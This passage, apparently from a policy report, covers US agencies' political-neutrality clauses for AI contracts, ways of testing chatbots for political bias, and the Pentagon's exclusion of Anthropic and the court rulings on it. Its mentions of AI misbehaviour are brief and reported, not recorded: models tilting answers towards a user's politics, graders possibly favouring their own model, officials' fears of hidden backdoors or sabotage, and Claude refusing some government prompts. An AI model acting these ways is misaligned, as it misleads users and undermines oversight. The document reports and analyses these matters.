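Vendors must test for systematic bias, using test suites that the government approves. Where feasible, these include prompt pairs, in which the tester asks the same question about opposing sides and compares the answers. Vendors must recheck compliance each year. If the department finds material bias, the vendor must correct it at its own expense. Remedies include adjustments to the model and, for repeated inaccuracies, "additional training or tuning". GSA's March draft, by contrast, had expressly ruled out retraining as a consequence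 of its licence.

In practice the department may rarely insist on it. The vendor only has to take reasonable measures to correct inaccuracy, and it can propose its own remedy for bias, so a new system prompt might be enough. A vendor that fails to correct a breach can lose payment and receive a poor past-performance evaluation, which can count against it in bids for other federal work.

The clause does not cover a large part of the department's AI use. It applies only where AI is a predominant function of the purchase, and it excludes management and operating contracts, under which outside organisations run most of the national laboratories. The department explained that the policy was complicated to apply to research and promised further guidance.

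### Defense's templates and a vendor with three customers

The Department of Defense issued its own contract language on 20 October 2026, the day after GSA's softened clause took effect, and kept the original principles. Harper describes three templates. The office that needs the model uses the first to select which documents to demand. The second tells bidders what to submit, and the third supplies wording for the contract itself. Military buyers can adapt all three to the risk of a purchase, so the Army and the Navy may ask for different things.

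The templates rely more on documents than on scores. R Street Institute's *Tech leader* recounts that in January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered benchmarks for model objectivity to be established within 90 days as "a primary procurement criterion". Harper says the October guidance requires buyers to obtain enough information to judge compliance, and that the amount can vary with how far removed the contractor is from the developer.

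A developer that sells one model to a civilian agency through GSA, to the Energy Department's headquarters and to the Army would have to satisfy all of these terms. A model that is neutral by default, as Energy's terms require, should also meet the other two sets of terms on behaviour. The developer would need paired-prompt tests and annual checks for Energy, a live system that the civilian agency can test automatically, and a file of documents that each Army buyer may want in a different form. Energy wants written notice before a material change that is likely to affect neutrality, factuality or safety, so the developer cannot rely on GSA's seven-day rule. Energy's terms also apply to subcontractors at every tier, including companies that GSA's clause does not now cover.

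None of this strictly requires a change to the public model. The developer could write a neutral system prompt for its federal customers and test only that configuration. But GSA's retreat saves the developer little work, because it must still meet its strictest customer's requirements.

### Whether any agency has enforced neutrality

Neither the reporting by Will, Harper and Wilkinson nor the law firms' alerts describe an agency suspending, refusing or terminating a vendor for breaching neutrality. Anthropic was excluded in early 2026 after a dispute over how the military could use its models. Eight months later GSA expanded its agreement with the company.

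No enforcement cases have been reported, but there has been little time for one to arise. Energy's clause dates from May 2026, and the GSA and Defense terms had been in force for less than seven weeks by early December. Enforcement may also leave no public trace, as when an official privately asks for a new system prompt or passes over a bidder after reading its model card. The lack of reported cases is therefore stronger evidence that no agency has publicly punished a vendor than that no vendor has felt pressure.

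Critics still cite Grok most, because the administration expanded its use despite their complaints to OMB. Officials can now less easily answer that xAI's September 2025 agreement predates the contract terms. OMB's memo covers new orders as well as new contracts, so an agency that ordered Grok after 11 December 2025 should have included terms on the principles. Under GSA's deviation, contracting officers may also add the October clause to existing contracts.

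The government can therefore test Grok on the same terms as its competitors. Grok's claims of "white genocide" in South Africa would be a plain example of unsolicited ideological content if users had not asked about the country. When xAI's agreement expires in 2027, GSA will have to decide whether to renew it and on what terms.

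## How political neutrality is measured and whether models have changed

To hold Grok or any other model to these terms, GSA would need a way to tell a neutral answer from a slanted one. Agencies can request bias results or run their own tests, but none appears to have published the questions, scoring rules or pass mark it would use. For now, officials who want a bias score have to rely on tests by developers, academics or journalists, which often give different results for the same model.

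### Four ways to look for slant

The oldest method is to give the model a political quiz written for people, such as the 62-statement Political Compass Test. The tester records whether the model agrees or disagrees with each statement and uses the quiz's scoring to place it on a left-right scale. *POW* (2025) describes an early round of testing in which ChatGPT's answers placed it on the left in 14 of 15 such quizzes. Models often decline to choose, so testers prompt them again. For Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, researchers put each question to a chatbot in three fresh chats and, if it refused to answer, told it up to five times to pick an option. Rozado (2025), in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, concedes that forcing a choice does not reflect how people typically use these systems.

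The result also depends on the questions. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) compares the answers of 66 models to two sets of Swiss questions. On Smartvote, which matches voters with candidates, the models agreed most with the Social Democrats and the Greens. On national referendums, their answers shifted towards the centrist parties. The study suggests that models may endorse progressive principles in the abstract but not progressive policies when shown the trade-offs and counterarguments.

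The Energy Department wants its vendors to test political neutrality with paired prompts. A tester might ask the model for a persuasive essay supporting the Democrats' healthcare policy and another supporting the Republicans'. A grader then compares the two replies for depth, evidence and willingness to help. This measures whether the model treats both sides equally and doesn't require it to have an opinion.

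Researchers can also show a model's answers to people from different parties and ask which way each answer leans. Andrew Hall, a political economist at the Stanford Graduate School of Business, and two coauthors found that users overwhelmingly saw a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models, according to the school. These ratings measure the slant users perceive, but a true answer can look slanted to someone who dislikes it.

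Testers can also count how often a model refuses requests from each side. This is easy to do and hard to dispute, but a model that refused every political question would look perfectly balanced. Google's Gemini came close to that in the Brookings test, where it consistently declined to answer.

### One paired-prompt test, two verdicts

Suppose an agency tests two models on four topics. On each topic, each model writes one essay arguing for the left-wing position and one arguing for the right-wing position, and a grader scores each essay out of ten.

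| Topic | Model A: left / right | Model B: left / right |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes | 9 / 6 | 8 / 7 |
| Guns | 6 / 9 | 8 / 7 |
| Immigration | 9 / 6 | 8 / 7 |
| Abortion | 6 / 9 | 8 / 7 |
| **Average gap (left minus right)** | **0** | **+1** |
| **Pairs within one point** | **0 of 4** | **4 of 4** |

If the agency averages the gaps, Model A scores as perfectly neutral and Model B as leaning left. If it counts the pairs in which the two essays score within one point of each other, Model B passes every time and Model A never does. Both rules are reasonable, because averaging detects a small but consistent tilt and counting pairs detects large gaps on individual topics, such as when someone who asks about guns gets a much worse essay than their opponent would.

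The Energy Department's clause forbids a model to "systematically favor" a side. Averaging a model's political lean across prompt pairs fits that wording better than counting the pairs it passes, as Anthropic's best-known score does. A model that scores 95 per cent on Anthropic's 1,350 pairs fails about 68 of them, and its score would be the same whether those failures all favoured one party or cancelled out.

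Two graders can also apply the same rule differently. When Anthropic had GPT-5 regrade a sample of 250 prompts, GPT-5 disagreed with Anthropic's own grader most about Meta's Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of replies when one sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. Whether Llama 4 is judged to treat both sides fairly therefore depends partly on whether the grader counts such replies as helpful.

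### What OpenAI and Anthropic found

For its October 2025 test, OpenAI wrote five questions on each topic, with wording that ranged from emotionally charged liberal to neutral to emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 graded the answers from 0 to 1, with lower scores better, on five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, voicing political opinions, covering one side more fully, and refusing without good reason. OpenAI's older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107. The company reported that GPT-5 cut bias by about 30 per cent, which on scores that low is three or four hundredths of a point. Charged liberal questions produced more bias than charged conservative ones.

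OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01 per cent of ChatGPT's responses show signs of political bias. This figure is weaker evidence of neutrality than it seems, because the total includes responses about things like recipes and code, and OpenAI attributes the low rate partly to how rarely people ask politically slanted questions.

OpenAI based the reference answers on its own Model Spec and used its own model as the grader, so the score mainly measures how closely ChatGPT follows OpenAI's idea of objectivity. *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views* argues that the company is really dealing with sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. This criticism applies to amplifying a user's view, but it applies less well to one-sided coverage, since a model can leave out an argument without flattering anyone.

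Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) covers 150 topics and nine kinds of task, from essays to jokes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded six models for even-handedness:

| Model | Even-handed pairs | Ran with a system prompt? |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | No |
| Grok 4 | 96% | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | Yes |
| GPT-5 | 89% | No |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | Yes |

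Anthropic treats the top four models as roughly equal. GPT-5's lower score is hard to interpret because Claude ran with a system prompt instructing it to be even-handed, while GPT-5 ran without one. Anthropic acknowledges that a system prompt can appreciably change the result. But Gemini scored highest and had no system prompt, so a model doesn't need one to score well.

Anthropic also counted how often replies mentioned the opposing view. Claude Opus 4.1 did so in 46 per cent of replies and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 35 per cent, although the two models scored nearly the same on even-handedness. A buyer who thinks a neutral essay should include counterarguments would prefer Opus, but the difference would not matter to one who wants a persuasive essay on request.

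Claude may favour itself when it grades its own answers. GPT-5 agreed with Sonnet 4.5 on 92 per cent of the even-handedness verdicts, whereas human graders in a similar exercise agreed 85 per cent of the time. This makes crude self-favouring unlikely, but models trained on similar text may miss the same biases. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) tries to reduce that risk by using judge models with different political leanings and defining neutrality in the grading instructions.

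In the newest developer figure, published on 14 October 2026, Anthropic scored Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 at 99 per cent for even-handedness. The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), an editorial from a machine-run news site, found no pair count, grader or margin of error for that run. The site tested Haiku and Sonnet on 36 pairs, and an outside judge passed between 34 and 36 of them. A model that passes 94 per cent of pairs would typically fail two in 36, so the test can't show whether Claude has improved since 2025. The site found stronger signs of unequal treatment in OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna than in Claude.

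### Independent tests and the case of Grok

In June 2026, the Washington Post got a much less flattering result when it put political questions to six models (Schaul, 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*). According to AInauten's digest of the article, the Post limited answers to 30 words, and GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80 per cent of its answers, while Gemini 3.1 Pro included both sides in more than 90 per cent. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 fell between them, with 43 per cent of its answers exclusively left-leaning and 57 per cent two-sided. Thirty words leave little room for a second side, so the limit may have turned slight preferences into one-sided answers. It can't be the whole explanation, though, because Gemini usually included both sides under the same limit.

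GPT's results were quite different in a study that gave models more room to write. Before Sweden's 2026 election, researchers had six models write roughly 148,000 texts on 107 political issues, including analyses, opinion pieces and social media posts. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) reports that GPT stood out for writing mostly neutral, balanced texts. No model clearly favoured a single party.

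A difference can also be real but too small to matter much, so an agency that bans "material" bias needs a threshold as well as a test. *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) compared four models' summaries of news on 1,018 political events with coverage from left-leaning and right-leaning outlets. Gemini's summaries leaned further right than the other models' by a statistically significant margin, but the average gap was at most 0.005.

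Grok's results vary most of all:

- On Anthropic's paired prompts, Grok 4 was among the most even-handed models.
- On the Political Compass Test, Brookings found a clear shift to the right, but Pew's quiz classed the same chatbot as an "establishment liberal".
- In the role-play scenarios of *PoliticsBench* (2026), Grok's average was slightly conservative but statistically indistinguishable from the centre. The other seven models all leaned left.
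- In the Post's test, Grok 4.3 gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, yet still gave exclusively left-leaning ones more often.
- In Sweden, it was the one model that stood apart, on migration, crime and gender.

These tests covered different versions of Grok, which explains some of the variation. But results also conflict for Arya, a chatbot that the conservative platform Gab built to reflect its values. Arya was the most conservative model on Brookings' quizzes, yet in the Post's test it gave left-leaning arguments twelve times as often as right-leaning ones. An official who had already decided to keep or drop Grok could cite a published test in support.

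### Whether a model can be neutral at all

According to Brookings, researchers at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI argued in June 2025 that complete neutrality is impossible because training text contains biases, users bring their own political signals to a conversation, and even a moderate position is a political position. The Swedish results illustrate the last point, because a model in the middle of Swedish politics would not necessarily be in the middle of American politics.

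The same researchers think developers can approximate neutrality. A model can decline to answer a political question, present all the reasonable viewpoints, or label its answer as slanted. These techniques work fairly well for questions such as whether to legalise euthanasia, where people who accept the same facts still disagree.

Giving both sides equal space, declining to answer and labelling an answer as partisan all work badly when someone asks whether human activity is the main cause of recent global warming. Climate scientists overwhelmingly agree that it is, while many Republican politicians dispute it. Equal space would mislead the user about the evidence, declining would withhold a well-established fact, and labelling the correct answer as partisan would be absurd. No accurate answer is equally agreeable to Republicans and Democrats, so on this question the truth-seeking principle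 conflicts with any definition of neutrality as the midpoint between the parties.

A developer can still largely approximate neutrality on climate change by separating the science from the policy. The model can state plainly what causes warming, then give the strongest arguments for and against a carbon tax, since whether to adopt one also depends on how people weigh costs, fairness and future generations. Someone still has to decide which claims count as settled, which is a problem for paired-prompt tests. An honest model writes a weaker essay, or adds more caveats, when asked to argue that humans are not warming the planet than when asked to argue that they are, so it scores lower on even-handedness. The tester can drop such pairs, but which ones to drop is also open to political dispute.

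In *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, Metaxa and Engler (2026) cite research in which optimising models for truthfulness produced a left-leaning bias, and warn that making models "unbiased" could reduce their accuracy. The order doesn't say which of its principles prevails when they conflict. GSA's softened October clause gives a developer better grounds for leaving a model's plain answer on global warming unchanged.

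Testing for political neutrality is still useful even though complete neutrality is impossible. If a model writes three detailed paragraphs for one party's tax plan and a few bullet points for the other's, the user has a fair complaint, and a paired-prompt test can detect the imbalance.

### Whether models have moved since July 2025

To tell whether models have changed, researchers need to ask them the same questions over time. Around September 2025, Brookings reused the exact wording of Rozado's 2024 questionnaires and found no meaningful move to the right among mainstream chatbots except Grok. This evidence is useful but early, because OMB had not yet issued its memo and agencies had not written their clauses. Grok's shift has a simpler explanation than the order. In July 2025 its owner, Elon Musk, publicly called one of its answers idiotic and promised a fix, and the next day's version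 answered differently.

A longer study, *Changing Tunes* (Nogueira et al., 2026), put 200 questions to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI every week for 36 weeks. The answers generally stayed neutral but drifted slightly to the right, often when a company released a new version, and became more hedged. This is the best evidence of a change, but it cannot identify the cause. All three companies held federal agreements in 2025, so the study has no comparison group unaffected by the order, and eight months is too short to separate a response to the order from an older trend.

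Models were already changing before Trump signed the order. *"Turning right"?* (2025) reports the results of more than 3,000 Political Compass tests on successive versions of ChatGPT. According to ZME Science's *ChatGPT seems to be shifting to the right*, versions from November 2023 were already edging rightward, though they remained on the left. Since early 2024, Anthropic has trained Claude on traits such as answering in a way that nobody could identify as conservative or liberal. OpenAI released GPT-5 two weeks after Trump signed the order, too soon for the order to explain much of its training.

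Later Claude models have changed too. Brookings found that Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, refused quiz questions far more often than Sonnet 4. In 2026, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.8 was substantially more likely than Opus 4.7 to acknowledge opposing views in political discussions. Both changes could be responses to the order, but they also fit the aims Anthropic was already training for.

If developers had trained their models to please the White House, we would expect the models to rate the president highly. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (Vasilyev, 2026) reports how five chatbot set-ups from Anthropic, Google and Mistral rated 40 presidential actions in September and October 2026, on a scale from −5 to +5 for their long-term effect on Americans. Obama's actions averaged +2.65, Biden's +2.04, Trump's first-term actions −0.67 and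 his second-term actions −2.95. All five set-ups ranked the administrations in the same order. Low scores don't prove bias, since the actions may deserve them, and Claude Opus 5, one of the raters, helped select the actions. But the scores make it hard to argue that the executive order has produced chatbots that flatter the president who signed it.

Developers also have commercial reasons to seek neutrality. Hall and his coauthors found that a small change to the prompt made many models more neutral and that more users trusted the result. A company with customers in both parties could well want neutral models without any government pressure. But user demand can also work against neutrality, because people tend to prefer models that share their views. Agência FAPESP's *Artificial intelligence acts as an 'ideological chameleon' and may deepen political polarization* (2026) reports that all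 21 models in one experiment adjusted their answers to the user's leaning.

*What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Algorithms+Elections Project, 2026) describes an audit in which 160 Americans used their own accounts to ask ChatGPT the same questions with its memory on and off, just before the midterms. With memory on, answers moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own side, a small effect. ChatGPT made outright voting recommendations in only two of 576 answers. A test on a new account would miss the slant because the model would have no user history to draw on.

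The order may have affected what companies publish more than how their models behave. OpenAI and Anthropic both released their bias tests within four months of the signing, and Fortune (2025) noted that Anthropic was promoting its neutrality just as the administration stepped up its campaign against "woke AI". However, Anthropic had been reporting bias assessments for each new model since February 2025, before the order.

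A single test is a poor guide to a model's political neutrality, or to whether it has changed, because companies change their services without notice. On five days in September 2026, Claude Opus 5 gave more neutral ratings in Vasilyev's study. At its highest effort setting, the share of actions it scored as having no material effect rose from about 2 per cent to 14 per cent, then fell back when Anthropic released the next model. Anyone who tested Claude only that week would have recorded a political shift that soon disappeared. Metaxa and Engler describe a similar episode in September 2025, when GPT-5 refused more questions about abortion while Texas legislators debated a bill on abortion medication. Its behaviour returned to normal a week later.

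To attribute a lasting change in models to the order, researchers would need answers to the same set of questions from before July 2025 through the December memo and the 2026 contract clauses. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election Season* (Cen et al., 2025) could supply part of the baseline, since it covers twelve models queried almost daily during that campaign. Researchers could also rerun old models whose weights they can still download.

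Researchers would then compare developers that sell to the US government with developers that don't. They would also compare topics the order names, such as systemic racism, with topics it leaves out, such as tariffs. If only the government suppliers' models had changed their answers, and mainly on the named topics, a general commercial trend would be a poor explanation. Running each model with and without its system prompt would help show whether the company had changed the model's training or only its instructions.

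The order could indirectly affect the comparison group. The Decoder suggests that Grok may have learned from other chatbots' outputs, and a foreign developer that trained on American models' answers could pick up their shift in the same way. Researchers also could not tell from the numbers whether a company feared losing contracts or wanted to please the president in other matters. They would need the company's internal records of why it made the change.

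## The exclusion of Anthropic after it refused the Pentagon's terms

The Department of Defense excluded Anthropic in March 2026 over what the military could do with Claude, not over how Claude answered political questions. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California has since found the exclusion unlawful, while the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit has upheld it under a different statute. Most of the facts below come from the district court's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin set out a largely undisputed record.

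### The agreement and the two limits

US intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025, Anthropic supplied national security users with Claude Gov, a separate government version, through partner companies. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

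Anthropic's usage policy for military work was looser than its public one. By January 2026 it allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas writes that autonomous warfare could involve a model identifying an object as a military target, deciding that the conditions for attack are met and launching the weapon without human involvement.

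In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and to allow the department, its contractors and its subcontractors "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept those on surveillance and autonomous warfare.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, objected to lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance for different reasons. He thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave, though a better model might remove that objection. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes possible practices that existing law was not written to address, and a better model would make that problem worse.

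Suppose an agency can lawfully buy the location records of millions of Americans from data brokers. A team of analysts could use those records to track only a few people, but a model could track everyone in them. No law forbids the purchase or the analysis, so an "any lawful use" term would let the agency use Claude for this, but Anthropic's policy would not allow it.

The department's own lawyers would usually be the first to judge what the law allows, and Anthropic would have no contractual grounds to object if it thought the law had fallen behind the technology.

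### The January strategy and the ultimatum

On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy that turned the request to Anthropic into a general rule. He instructed officials to put "any lawful use" language into any department contract for AI services. In the same section, he promised "Hard-Nosed Realism" in place of "Utopian Idealism".

Hegseth ordered benchmarks for model objectivity the same month, which could give a developer a reason to retrain its model. The lawful-use rule that Anthropic and the department disagreed over applies only to the contract.

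Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, traded draft language by email from December to early March. Judge Lin found the emails consistently respectful, but both sides were blunter in public. In a January essay, Amodei called for a hard line against AI abuses within democracies, and news reports quoted Hegseth as saying the department would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

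The two men met on 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them and that no vendor would hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the department, the department's partners or any other agency. Alternatively, he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private companies to supply what national defence needs, to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions.

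The claim that Claude endangered military systems is hard to reconcile with the threat to force Anthropic to keep supplying it. Judge Lin later treated the inconsistency as evidence that officials did not really fear sabotage. The threats of exclusion and compulsion make sense together as bargaining, though, because each gave Anthropic another reason to accept the Pentagon's terms. Hegseth did not carry out the threat of compulsion. Compulsion would have intruded more on Anthropic's choices than the loss of a customer, because Anthropic could not have kept its policy.

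On 26 February Amodei publicly refused. He wrote that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the department wanted. He had repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

### From one contract to every agency

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave agencies such as the Department of Defense six months to phase it out. He called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and threatened it with civil and criminal consequences if it did not help with the transition.

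A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was directing the department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with the company. Taken literally, this would have barred a firm that sold boots to the Army from using Claude to answer its customers' emails.

Civilian agencies complied within days. GSA suspended Anthropic's models on USAi, its AI service for other agencies, and the Treasury, the State Department and the Department of Veterans Affairs cut off access or cancelled their arrangements. The National Nuclear Security Administration told its teams to pause work that used the models. Trump used the language of the campaign against "woke AI", but he was not enforcing the order on ideological neutrality, since neither he nor Hegseth had cited a biased or inaccurate answer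 from Claude.

On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its brief to the D.C. Circuit. The statutes define the risk in similar terms, but the differences mattered in court.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| **Who might cause harm** | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| **What they might do** | Sabotage a national security system, maliciously add unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage an IT product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
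| **To what end** | To surveil, deny, disrupt or "otherwise degrade" the system | To surveil, deny, disrupt or "otherwise manipulate" the product |
| **Reviewing court** | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| **Result** | Unlawful (27 August 2026) | Upheld, 2 to 1 (25 September 2026) |

The department's entire analysis for the section 3252 designation was a four-page memo that Michael had written the day before. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the model might contain hidden biases or backdoors. He wrote that the risk had grown when Anthropic insisted on terms that went beyond the law and when it became "increasingly hostile" in the press. Two days after writing the memo, Michael told Amodei in an email about the latest draft contract, "I think we are very close here."

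### Contract limits and trained refusals

The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that can detect and sometimes block harmful activity in real time. Claude Gov's safeguards recorded a risk score for each prompt, but they could not block anything, and Anthropic could not see the scores.

Anthropic also could not see the military's prompts, and it could not alter or shut down a model once the department had deployed it. It therefore had no technical means of enforcing its policy, which Judge Lin called "a purely contractual limit". If an officer had used Claude Gov for mass surveillance, the model might have refused some requests because of its training, but Anthropic would probably not have known about the breach.

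Hegseth was therefore asking Anthropic to give up a promise from its customer, not to retrain Claude.

An earlier incident came closer to a dispute about the model's values. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Judge Lin does not list the prompts, but they may have included detailed questions about dangerous pathogens. Disease scientists ask such questions as part of their job, but there is good reason for a model that anyone can use to treat them with caution. Anthropic worked quietly with its partners and the government to adjust the model's behaviour for this one customer, and Lin found no evidence that the CDC was dissatisfied.

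The line between use and values became less clear once the case reached the courts. The D.C. Circuit relied partly on Claude's refusals, noting that restrictions Anthropic "encodes" into the model had stopped it more than once from doing what government users asked. Katsas also counted Claude's constitution among the restrictions, including training that makes the model respect "individual privacy and political freedom". According to Lawfare's summary of the government's position in California, officials worried that undisclosed guardrails reflecting the company's private view of morality could endanger troops and civilians.

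The department first objected to a contract term and later cited how Anthropic trains its models. That shift is understandable, because an official who thinks a company will not let the military do something lawful will wonder whether it has trained the same reluctance into its model. But it means a developer cannot count on keeping a dispute about its usage policy separate from its alignment choices.

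### The military's need for a dependable supplier

Commanders who build a model into intelligence or planning systems have to know that it will work when they need it. If the supplier decides during a war that an operation breaches its policy, the commanders may have no replacement ready. Anthropic's inability to switch Claude off helps only a little, because the department would still have to stop using Claude for the operation or break its contract, and a supplier that objected could decline to provide the next version of the model.

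The wording of the limits adds to the uncertainty. If a person approves a list of targets and a drone later picks one of them, reasonable people could disagree about whether that is autonomous warfare. The department did not want Anthropic to decide such cases.

Michael gave two examples of the problem. He said that at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the department it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its red lines. Anthropic offered this as flexibility, but a commander under attack cannot wait for a company to answer the phone. Later, an Anthropic executive questioned the use of Claude in an ongoing operation while speaking to a software vendor that supported the operation. Amodei told the department, before it took any action against Anthropic, that the company did not object to that use. The D.C. Circuit nevertheless accepted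 that the dispute had left the department unsure whether Claude would perform as needed.

Another argument, based on democratic accountability, is that voters can remove a president whose military decisions they dislike, but not Anthropic's executives. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects when the supplier of a mission-critical system reserves control over lawful military uses of it. Thayer works at the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank, and filed a brief supporting the government.

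These are good reasons for the department to choose another supplier, and Judge Lin agreed that it was free to do so. They also support keeping Claude out of military systems that contractors build, because otherwise the department could cancel its own agreement and still depend on Anthropic through a contractor's product. They do not explain why the Treasury had to stop using Claude, or why a boot manufacturer should stop using it.

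In court, the Justice Department gave up the broadest version of the ban. According to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, government lawyers said that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the department. Under the section 3252 designation, a contractor could even use Claude, under a general licence, to write software for a national security system. That is hard to reconcile with Michael's warning about hidden backdoors, since a sabotaged model could write sabotaged code for that system.

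### Why the California court found retaliation

Judge Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech. Under the test she applied, Anthropic had to show that its protected speech was a substantial motivating factor in the government's actions. The government then had to show that it would have taken the same actions anyway.

Lin found direct evidence of the motive in the government's own words. Hegseth had denounced Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "Silicon Valley ideology", and Michael had listed the company's statements to the press among the reasons its risk level had risen. Officials had also announced the punishment on social media before completing the findings the statute requires. Lin thought this made sense only as an attempt to make a public example of the company.

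The government replied that it would have acted the same way if Anthropic had refused the term quietly. Lin did not accept this. The department had cleared Anthropic for classified work and praised its product during the two years that the company's limits had been in place. The government had also told the court that Anthropic might secretly change a future model to suit its "moral and policy judgments" whatever the contract said. Lin reasoned that if the government feared this, Anthropic could not have avoided the designation by signing, so its refusal to sign could not fully explain the designation.

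By then, little remained of the technical case for the designation. The government no longer defended the claim that Anthropic could interfere with a deployed model, and it conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI. Its remaining concern was that a new version might contain a hidden flaw. Lin pointed out that the department and its cloud providers test each version before approving it. Such tests cannot rule out every hidden behaviour, so the concern has some basis, but it applies to every developer, and Anthropic differed only in that the government did not trust it.

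Officials also kept working with the company. In April, Amodei and senior White House officials discussed collaborating on Mythos, Anthropic's new model. News reports cited in the order said that the National Security Agency had begun to deploy it. Lin thought that no government would work this way with a company it suspected of sabotage.

She also held that the government had violated due process by giving Anthropic no chance to respond before it acted, and that Hegseth had exceeded section 3252 and acted arbitrarily. She rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had violated the separation of powers. *supply chain risk*, a collection of Techdirt blog posts by Gellis and Masnick, reports that she set aside the designation and issued a permanent injunction.

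### Why the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion

In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the section 4713 designation while the case was pending, an early sign of how much weight it would give to military judgment. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial management of how the military obtains vital AI during an active conflict.

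On 25 September, Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao upheld the designation, relying heavily on their reading of two verbs. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) reports that the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to grant or allow it. Neither definition requires bad intent. Katsas wrote that the designation could rest on "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in the case, considers the ruling a troubling precedent for contractors.

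Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought this definition far too broad. On the majority's reading, she wrote, a person manipulates a doorknob by turning it. She agreed that the word can mean this but argued that the surrounding words in the statute narrow its meaning. Sabotage and the malicious introduction of unwanted functions are hostile acts, she reasoned, so "otherwise manipulate" should also refer to deliberate subversion by deceptive means. Reason's *Anthropic's First Amendment Claim Against Department of War Rejected* (2026) reproduces this part of her opinion.

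Henderson also warned that, under the definition, a supplier willing and able to enforce restrictions the department finds unreasonable would pose "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) objects that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words described different threats.

The text gives the majority some support. Congress put "maliciously" before one item on the list but not before "manipulate". It also wrote "any person" in section 4713, where section 3252 has "an adversary". But Henderson's reading better explains why Congress called the whole category a supply chain risk. A company that openly states its conditions before the customer signs is an ordinary vendor whose terms the customer may dislike.

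The majority's definition fits a trained refusal at least as well as a contract clause, because a developer that trains a model to refuse certain requests is controlling how the product operates and declining to allow some uses of it. If the ruling stands, an agency head could cite a developer's alignment choices as a supply chain risk without alleging any hidden purpose. The agency head would still have to determine in writing that the exclusion was necessary for national security and that less intrusive measures were not reasonably available. Since every leading model refuses some requests, those two findings would be developers' main remaining protection under the statute.

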